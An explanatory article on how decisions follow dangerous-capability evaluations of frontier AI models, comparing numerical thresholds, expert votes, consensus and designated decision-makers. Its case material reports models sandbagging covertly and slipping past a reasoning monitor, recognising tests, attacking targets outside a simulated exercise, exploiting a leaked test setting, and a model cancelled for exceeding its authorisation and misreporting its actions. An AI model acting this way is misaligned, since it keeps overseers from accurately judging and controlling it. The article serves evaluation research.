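# How it is decided whether an AI system passes a safety evaluation: numerical criteria, votes, consensus and designated decision-makers

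## What has to be decided after a safety test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that someone could use to cause severe harm, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and sometimes bring in government agencies or independent organisations to run more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results. A test yields a score or a set of observations, and somebody still has to judge how dangerous the model is and whether to release it. That judgement may be made by applying a numerical threshold set in advance, by a vote of experts, by consensus or by one accountable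 person, and the choice of procedure can change which models are released.

### From a score to a judgement

Developers publish policies, called safety frameworks, on which capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is among the more explicit. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it by August 2026 because its models were nearing or reaching the highest danger levels it describes. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI starts with automated tests. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on fixing laboratory processes that go wrong. If the results leave doubt, the company can add what it calls deep dives, which may be manual testing by experts, laboratory studies or assessments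 by outside organisations.

Testers also try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's testers use the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and the best supporting software they have. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to use the same model.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection, and it is usually described in words rather than as a score. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. No automated test measures this directly, so OpenAI treats its tests as proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score at which the model may have reached the capability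 threshold. OpenAI then uses what it calls holistic judgement to decide whether the model has reached it, which includes judging how sound the tests were.

A score can be wrong in either direction. Bengio and colleagues point out that many models now score near the top of some tests, so those tests can no longer be used to distinguish between them, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. They add that failing to find a risk is weak evidence that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little access or time.

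A high score needs interpretation too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed GPT-6 Astra, a model that scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and chained them into full attacks. The company based its conclusion on all of this evidence, and the perfect score was one of the weaker parts.

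### Three decisions

Three separate decisions follow a safety test. The first is whether the model has reached a capability threshold (the threshold finding). The second is whether the protections around the model are strong enough for what it can do (the safeguard finding). The third is whether to release the model, withhold it, or limit who may use it (the release decision).

Developers usually make the findings in sequence. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an "if-then" structure: if a model reaches a dangerous capability, then the developer examines whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. A mistaken finding that the model has not reached that capability can therefore end the inquiry before anyone has looked closely at the safeguards.

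OpenAI made all three decisions about Astra within a month. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for cyberattack ability. Because of this doubt, it tightened security and paused some internal work. On 1 September, OpenAI announced a firm threshold finding that Astra had reached Critical, and a safeguard finding that the protections sufficed for release. Part of the evidence for the safeguard finding was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of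 organisations got access first, with paying users to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

A pass here means any finding that lets the model go forward, either because the model is below the threshold or because it is above the threshold but has sufficient safeguards.

A developer can also withhold a model when there is no new threshold finding. Later that September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that it had been due in October. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which drew on Reuters, OpenAI cancelled the release because the model fell short of its standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done.

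The three decisions also call for different knowledge. A virologist may be able to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but not whether a monitoring system would catch a determined misuser. Whoever makes the release decision has to weigh broader matters, including the model's benefits and its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. That person also has to consider several dangers together. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that developers tend to judge risks one at a time and rarely state how they combine the separate judgements, or whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to reject the model.

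Companies divide the work differently. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses capability and safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on release. In the 2025 Anthropic policy excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a second named officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold and also make the decisions about deployment.

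### Writing the rule and applying it

Someone must write down what counts as too dangerous before anyone can judge a particular model. Standards bodies and legislators write these rules for many products at once, and developers and regulators apply them to individual models.

General safety standards mostly prescribe the order of steps. Under the international standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

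Governments have occasionally set numerical thresholds for AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Both thresholds use the amount of training computation as a proxy for capability. Crossing one brings extra duties for the developer but does not determine whether the model is safe to release.

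For dangerous capabilities, lawmakers have largely told developers to set their own thresholds. Under this arrangement, the same company sets the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, collects the relevant provisions. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining their own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's existing practice fits both sets of rules.

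The thresholds are hard to compare, and two companies could reach different findings from identical test results even if each applied its own rule correctly. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it examined. Two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft prefers thresholds in words because they leave more flexibility while the science is at an early stage. The wording also varies. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons.

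Whoever writes the rule has to choose how much danger is tolerable, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this choice belongs to society as well as to technical staff. Applying the rule ought to be closer to a question of fact, but phrases such as "significantly help" or "sufficiently minimize" leave much of the choice to whoever applies them. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk, so at present nobody is in a position to check those decisions before a release.

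### Four ways of deciding

A numerical criterion is a measurable value, fixed before the test, that either decides the outcome or triggers a further step. If a model counts as dangerous by definition once it solves 50 tasks, applying the rule only requires counting, and all the judgement goes into choosing the tasks and the value. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are a weaker type of criterion that only triggers a further step. When a model crosses one, OpenAI's reviewers examine it more closely but are not bound to a particular finding.

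In a vote, each expert reaches a verdict and a counting rule turns the verdicts into an outcome, so the same verdicts can lead to different outcomes under different rules. If two of five experts vote to hold a model back, the model is released under simple majority but held back if any single expert can block the release.

Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points. A group that works by consensus has to address a serious objection, whereas a voting group can outvote the objector. Some groups reach consensus through the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires until their views converge.

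A designated decision-maker is a named person or office-holder who has the authority to decide, even if advisers disagree. This person may be the head of a company or a public official.

Most designated decision-makers have an advisory panel, a group that examines the evidence and makes a recommendation but does not decide. The panel may vote or seek consensus on what to recommend, but it is still advisory if the person in charge can overrule it. OpenAI explicitly allows its leadership to decide without the advisory group's recommendation, so the group cannot hold up a decision by withholding one. Any decision procedure also needs a default rule for cases where the evidence does not settle the question or the deciders cannot agree.

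### Two errors

Any of these procedures can produce a false pass, which lets through a model that is too dangerous, or a false alarm, which holds back or restricts a model that is safe enough.

| | Model is in fact too dangerous | Model is in fact safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model goes forward | False pass | Correct pass |
| Model held back or restricted | Correct restriction | False alarm |

OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, so low recall produces false passes. Precision is the share of flagged models that are truly dangerous, so low precision means many flags are false alarms.

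With a given test, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Lowering the danger threshold from 50 tasks to 40 catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. The EU's Code of Practice favors lower thresholds because it requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' own thresholds often lack such a margin.

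Wrongly passing a system and wrongly restricting it do unequal harm, and to different people. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a false pass could contribute to one of those. A false alarm prevents useful work. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate users, including people defending computer systems against attack. False alarms are also harder to discover afterwards, because nobody sees what the restricted model would have done in wider use. A decision-maker with no disasters on record may have judged well, been needlessly strict, or been lucky.

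### An invented case

The four procedures can be compared using one hypothetical case. A developer tests a new model on 100 tasks taken from the work of making a known biological weapon. Before the test, the developer set the danger threshold at 50 solved tasks. The model solves 45.

Five expert reviewers then examine the model, and each judges it dangerous or safe. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a safe one. They decide only the threshold finding. Decisions about safeguards and release would come afterwards.

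The 70% is the share of dangerous models that a reviewer flags, not the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, which also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose one reviewer examines 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. The reviewer flags 7 of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 safe ones, so only 7 of the 25 flags, or 28%, are correct. If 50 of the 100 models were dangerous, the same reviewer would flag 35 dangerous models and 10 safe ones, and about 78% of the flags would be correct. The case does not specify how common dangerous models are or whether the five reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

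## The case for letting a number decide

By the time a developer tests a finished model, it has usually spent a lot of money on it, and competitors may be about to release something similar. Under that pressure, the developer can easily find reasons to tolerate a worrying result. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that setting a limit in advance guards against this motivated reasoning, because the company has already committed to how much danger is too much. A limit also links the result to an action. Without one, a company can commission a careful estimate of the danger and then release the model regardless.

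Outsiders can check a number more easily than a committee's judgement. If a developer publishes the tasks, the scoring method and the threshold, another laboratory can rerun the test and see whether the model crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) links thresholds to accountability for the same reason, and warns that without them, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. Setting thresholds early also gives developers and governments time to prepare, since protections against biological or cyber misuse can be slow to build.

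A numerical criterion also makes it easier to hold developers to the same standard. Two companies using the same test will agree on whether a model solved 50 tasks, even if they disagree about whether it would "significantly help" a novice. Numbers can also help a single company treat different dangers consistently. Koessler and colleagues point out that a developer who sets each capability threshold separately may tolerate far more risk in one area than in another, and that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would expose the difference.

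Much depends on what the number measures. Existing criteria use training compute, test scores, the rate of AI progress or estimated risk.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers commonly estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would exceed it. Training compute is the only criterion here that the developer can calculate before training starts.

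A developer whose model is above the EU's threshold has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The revoked US order had a higher threshold and mainly required developers to notify the government and report on their security and test results.

Compute is a poor measure of danger because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms now let developers build high-risk systems with less compute. A compute threshold can therefore miss small dangerous models and burden evaluators with large harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The EU's presumption works roughly this way, and the European Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold.

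### Test scores

Scores measure the danger more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives the indicative thresholds for four tests of practical biology. All four relate to the High threshold, which concerns help to novices.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Basis of the threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
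|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

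OpenAI counted Astra as above the line on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treated it as High. Astra declined many of the hands-on questions in the third of these tests, and its score there is below the line if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes.

A threshold based on experts' scores has a clear meaning, since a model above it troubleshoots better than about four in five experts. But with only 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on two or three people's scores, so the threshold is uncertain. A model would also have to do more than answer such questions well to enable a novice to make a weapon.

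The higher Critical threshold, which concerns novel weapons or production without human help, has no obvious human score for comparison. OpenAI introduced three new tests with Astra and set their cutoffs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The cutoff is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra's best result was 0.40. OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and says they were difficult to set.

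Scores can measure safeguards as well as dangerous abilities. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts chatbots into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, by how often they respond unsafely to hazardous prompts. A regulator or customer could require a minimum grade without interpreting the raw results.

### Rate of progress

Some developers worry that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep up. A test of the model alone may not reveal this, so they also watch how fast the whole field, or their own company, is progressing.

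Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, or if Anthropic expects it to. The company compares the new pace with what it would have expected and with the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three model generations, without much help from AI.

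To "double" the rate of AI progress is to fit two normal years of progress into one. Improvements in AI multiply, so if developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement. Doubling the rate would then bring a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement in a year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling the rate is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort need not produce twice the progress.

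OpenAI has a similar criterion with a much higher threshold. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By Anthropic's arithmetic, five normal years of progress in one year would be a 9<sup>5</sup>-fold improvement, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI also has a High threshold, which comes before Critical and which it describes in words. A model meets it by helping as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant would.

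Even Anthropic's criterion depends partly on judgment, because it also requires it to be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, caused much of the doubling, and no count can establish that. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, it concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration.

### Estimated risk

Other industries often set limits on risk itself, meaning the likelihood of a given harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries that use two limits require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further measures would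 cost grossly more than they are worth.

Koessler and colleagues, who collect these examples, think that risk limits are in theory the best criterion for AI too. A risk limit refers directly to the harm society cares about and lets the developer find the cheapest way of staying below it. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that the model causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

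Their objection is practical. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, but there is little incident data for frontier AI, and the worst outcomes are rare or unprecedented. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. When estimates are this uncertain, a company that needs a low risk estimate can usually produce one that looks credible. Fixing the limit in advance stops the company from changing it later but gives it a stronger reason to adjust the estimate.

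Choosing the limit is also hard. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, even though the regulators have far better data than anyone has about AI.

They therefore recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. To derive a threshold from a limit, a company would map the steps from a model's abilities to the harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Until risk estimates improve, neither the limit nor the estimate should decide anything alone.

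Expert judgement is the obvious way to get from a test score to an estimate of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of making a biological weapon to a different assessor, partly so that no single person can steer the overall estimate. A made-up example shows how fragile such an estimate can be. Suppose the experts think that an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at each of five stages, given success at the earlier ones, and that a model with a certain test score would raise this to 45%. The chance of completing all five stages then rises from 0.24% to about 1.8%. If the experts' 45% is wrong by ten percentage points at every stage, in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 5%. That is a tenfold range, and the experts would still need to estimate how many people would try.

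Work since 2024 has improved the method more than the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues describe two proposals from 2025, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, that adapt risk assessment from nuclear power and aviation, but they find that such methods have had only limited use in frontier AI. OpenAI's survey for the new biology tests suggests how much experts can currently supply. They helped to choose a score that should cause concern, which is useful but much less informative than a probability of harm. Anthropic has moved away from precise criteria altogether for most dangers, saying that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, but admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument good.

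### A score of 45

If the number decides the invented case, the model's 45 solved tasks put it below the threshold of 50.

The 100 tasks, however, are only a sample of the similar tasks the developer could have chosen. The score only estimates the share of that larger pool that the model can solve, which is the figure that matters. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 35% to 55%, so the model's true ability could be well below the line or clearly above it.

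More tasks would narrow the interval. If the model still solved 45%, the developer would need about 400 tasks to bring the upper end just below 50%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The developer could also keep the 100 tasks and add a safety margin by requiring the whole interval to lie below 50. A model would then pass only if it solved 40 tasks or fewer. The table compares this stricter rule with the original one and with a longer test, for models of different true ability. By the developer's definition, the models in the last two rows are dangerous.

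| Share of all such tasks the model can solve | Chance of passing: under 50 of 100 | Chance of passing: 40 or fewer of 100 | Chance of passing: under 200 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97% | 54% | over 99% |
| 45% | 82% | 18% | 97% |
| 50% | 46% | 3% | 48% |
| 55% | 13% | under 1% | 2% |

Under the original rule, a model exactly at the threshold passes almost half the time. The margin cuts this to 3%, but it also fails most models whose true ability is 45%, which are safe by the same definition. A longer test reduces both errors, but no number of tasks would settle the case of a model exactly at the threshold.

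These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. OpenAI's test on unpublished protocols, for example, has 156 questions, three on each of 52 protocols. If the 100 tasks in the invented case came in 20 groups of five, and the model solved either all or none of each group, the test would provide only as much information as 20 independent tasks. The interval would then run from about 23 to 67.

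Sampling error is still the easiest problem with a test score to handle, because the developer can calculate it. It is harder to tell whether the score measures the right thing.

### When the score is too low

Weak elicitation produces false passes, because a model that could solve 60 tasks with better prompting or tools may solve only 45 in the test. Refusals have the same effect. Suppose that the model in the invented case refused 20 tasks and solved 45 of the other 80. Its score is 45% if refusals count as failures, 56% if they are left out, and 65% if they count as successes. The finding then depends on how the scoring instructions treat refusals. In practice, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra's biological abilities, leaves them out. Developers can deal with this by fixing the counting method along with the threshold,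 or by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

A model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to deal with. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag covertly but not whether it tends to. OpenAI still concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

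A safety margin is the standard response to weak elicitation, but it has to be large enough. The ten-task margin in the invented case covers sampling error but may be too small for sandbagging, which lowered Astra's score by 16 points. A developer can roughly estimate the right margin by measuring how much scores rise as testers put in more effort. If scores are still rising when testing ends, the last score is a poor guide to the model's limit.

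### Leaked and saturated tests

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, is an example of the opposite error. The test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each degree of control it gains over the program, and full credit if it can run code of its choosing in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting.

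OpenAI found evidence that remembering published flaws had helped Astra. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to take control. A score raised by memory overstates the model's ability to work on unfamiliar flaws. The test is also saturated, so even a much stronger model could not score higher.

The replacement test used only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The leak had inflated the score without creating a false impression of the model, but OpenAI had to build a second test to find that out.

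Leaks can also come from the test itself. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to identify which of several candidate proteins would bind to a target. Testers did not reveal how many would, but some intermediate versions of Astra worked out that only one would from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

The natural remedy is to keep tests hidden and renew them often. Three of OpenAI's new biology tests use unpublished laboratory data for this reason. But secrecy weakens one of the main arguments for numerical criteria, because outsiders cannot rerun a hidden test. A reasonable compromise is for an independent body to hold the tasks and run them on every developer's models, while publishing the method and the passing score.

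Independent tests do not always agree with the developer's. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, watched Astra break into a hardened browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections. They then asked it to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A rule based on ExploitBench would have classed Astra as dangerous, while a rule that required it to solve one of Irregular's hardest challenges would not have. Someone had to decide which evidence mattered more, so the case for relying on a single score looks weak here.

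### Models that recognise tests

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

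A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. The institute could not tell whether Astra would attack a real target.

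These results mostly concern how a model behaves, so they bear more on the safeguard finding than on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. For capability tests, the main worry is that a model would recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

One reply is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra take the last step. An AI judge tried to pick the real run from each pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra produced 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned being tested, so recognition does not seem to explain the improvement. This check has a significant gap, because it catches only recognition that the model writes down,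 and OpenAI also found that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

### Tuning to the test

When a score decides whether a company can sell a product, the company has a reason to improve the score by any available means. On tests of dangerous ability, a lower score is better. Training a model to refuse biology questions can lower its score without removing any of its knowledge, and the developer may not intend this effect. A developer facing a compute threshold could stop training just below it.

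Tuning can also raise the scores of safeguards. If a company trains a model to resist a list of known tricks and then tests it on the same list, the result is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. To address this, OpenAI used an AI attacker that had played no part in training to write half of the prompts in its tests of resistance to known tricks. This approach works as long as the developer keeps the training and test material separate, and an outside tester can give better assurance of that than the developer can.

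### Lines that move

A number fixed in advance protects against pressure only if it stays fixed. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and another took effect in July. The May version revised a capability threshold. The 2026 policy also dropped an earlier commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but a limit set in advance was supposed to hold against this kind of argument.

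OpenAI's record on Astra is more encouraging. The company said that the model had reached its Critical threshold. The definition of Critical it applied in September matches the one it had published in April 2025, even though it was by then rewriting its framework, most of which dated back to 2023 according to Axios.

However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the individual tests and is not much of a commitment. OpenAI publishes the details in system cards, which come out with the models. For the three biology tests introduced with Astra, readers therefore saw the thresholds and the scores at the same time, and had to trust that the company had set the thresholds before it had the scores.

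Banning all changes would be a mistake, because OpenAI had good reason to retire a test that gave away its answer. It would be more useful to publish each change with its reasons, and to judge a model by the criteria in force when its training began. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate authority to set risk limits, and giving them that role would also mean that developers no longer controlled the limits. Governments can change limits too, as the revoked US order shows, but they have to do it in public.

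### Numbers that trigger a review

Most of these failures do less damage if exceeding a limit triggers a closer examination instead of deciding the outcome. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk limit could oblige a company to carry out further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. This keeps much of the appeal of numbers, because the developer cannot ignore the result and outsiders can see whether the review took place. It also means that a flawed test wastes some experts' time instead of blocking a safe model.

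A numerical threshold is less reliable when a model scores below it. Under OpenAI's framework, if no automated test crosses its indicative threshold, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. Weak elicitation, sandbagging and refusals all lower scores, so the models that most need further review may not get it.

Two cutoffs work better than one, much as in nuclear regulation. In the invented case, the 95% interval lies wholly below 50 if the model solves 40 tasks or fewer, and wholly above 50 if it solves 60 or more. The developer could decide by score alone in those two ranges, with occasional spot checks on low scores, and send scores from 41 to 59 to reviewers. A model whose true ability is exactly at 50 would then go to review about 94% of the time, instead of passing or failing almost at random. With 400 tasks, the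 middle range would shrink to scores between about 45% and 55%, and fewer models would need a review. On the original test, the score of 45 falls in the middle range, so the five experts decide.

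## The case for a vote of experts

The five reviewers know things about the model that a score of 45 leaves out. One may recognise that the tasks it failed are the ones that usually defeat real attackers, while another may have noticed that the testers gave it poor tools. A vote uses this knowledge and still produces a decision on a known date, even if the reviewers disagree. Anyone who wants a particular result also has to win over several people instead of one. The best-known argument for voting is mathematical and dates from the eighteenth century.

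### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet asked how reliable a majority is when a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his result as the first and simplest of a family of such theorems. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. With an odd number *n* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

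C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>

for every *k* from (n + 1)/2 up to *n*. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters out of *n*. The sum rises as the group grows, and it approaches certainty. Independent mistakes tend to fall on both sides and cancel out, while correct votes accumulate.

Each reviewer in the invented case recognises a dangerous model 70% of the time and clears a safe one 80% of the time. Both figures are above one half, so the theorem applies to dangerous and safe models separately. A majority vote among five reviewers catches 84% of dangerous models, a vote among 11 catches 92%, and a vote among 21 catches 97%. The false alarm rate also falls, from 20% for a single reviewer to 6% for five and about 1% for 11.

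If *p* is below one half, the theorem implies that adding experts makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose that a model hides its abilities so well that each reviewer has only a 40% chance of recognising the danger. A majority vote of five reviewers would then catch it 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 only 17% of the time. For a new kind of danger, nobody may know whether the experts are more likely to be right than wrong about it.

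### How many flags should block a model

The theorem concerns majority votes, but a panel can use any counting rule. The table shows the results in the invented case when the panel needs one flag, two flags, and so on to block a model (find it dangerous).

| Flags needed to block the model | Dangerous models caught | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.8% | 67% |
| Two of five | 97% | 26% |
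| Three of five (majority) | 84% | 6% |
| Four of five | 53% | 0.7% |
| All five | 17% | 0.03% |

If one flag is enough to stop a model, a dangerous model gets through only when all five reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%. But a safe model then passes only if all five clear it, which has a probability of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The same five reviewers can therefore stop most models or only a few, depending on how many flags the rule requires.

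The right number of flags to require depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a false pass is than a false alarm. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. Lowering the requirement from three flags to two prevents about 1.3 false passes per 100 models but causes about 18 more false alarms. That is worth doing if a false pass is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again to one flag prevents only 0.28 more false passes and causes 37 more false alarms, so a false pass would have to be about 130 times as bad to justify this.

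A developer that adopts majority voting because it seems fair has therefore taken a position on this ratio, perhaps without noticing. For harms that could involve thousands of deaths, a ratio below 14 is hard to defend, especially since the reviewers decide only whether the threshold has been met. A false alarm at that stage usually leads to stronger safeguards and some delay, and the developer may still release the model.

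### When every reviewer reads the same report

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. Reviewers of an AI model usually work from the same test results, which one team produced and wrote up. If that team failed to draw out the model's full ability, all the reviewers will underestimate it.

Suppose that one report in five misleads every reviewer into judging a dangerous model safe. The majority then catches 84% of dangerous models in the other four-fifths of cases, or about 67% overall, which is slightly worse than a single reviewer with a reliable report. Even if one flag is enough to block a model, the reviewers now catch only 80%, and adding more reviewers cannot raise that figure.

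Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the violation of independence notorious and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. This fits the invented case, where a single reviewer who depends on the same reports catches 56% of dangerous models. The panel of five is a real improvement, but adding more reviewers soon stops helping.

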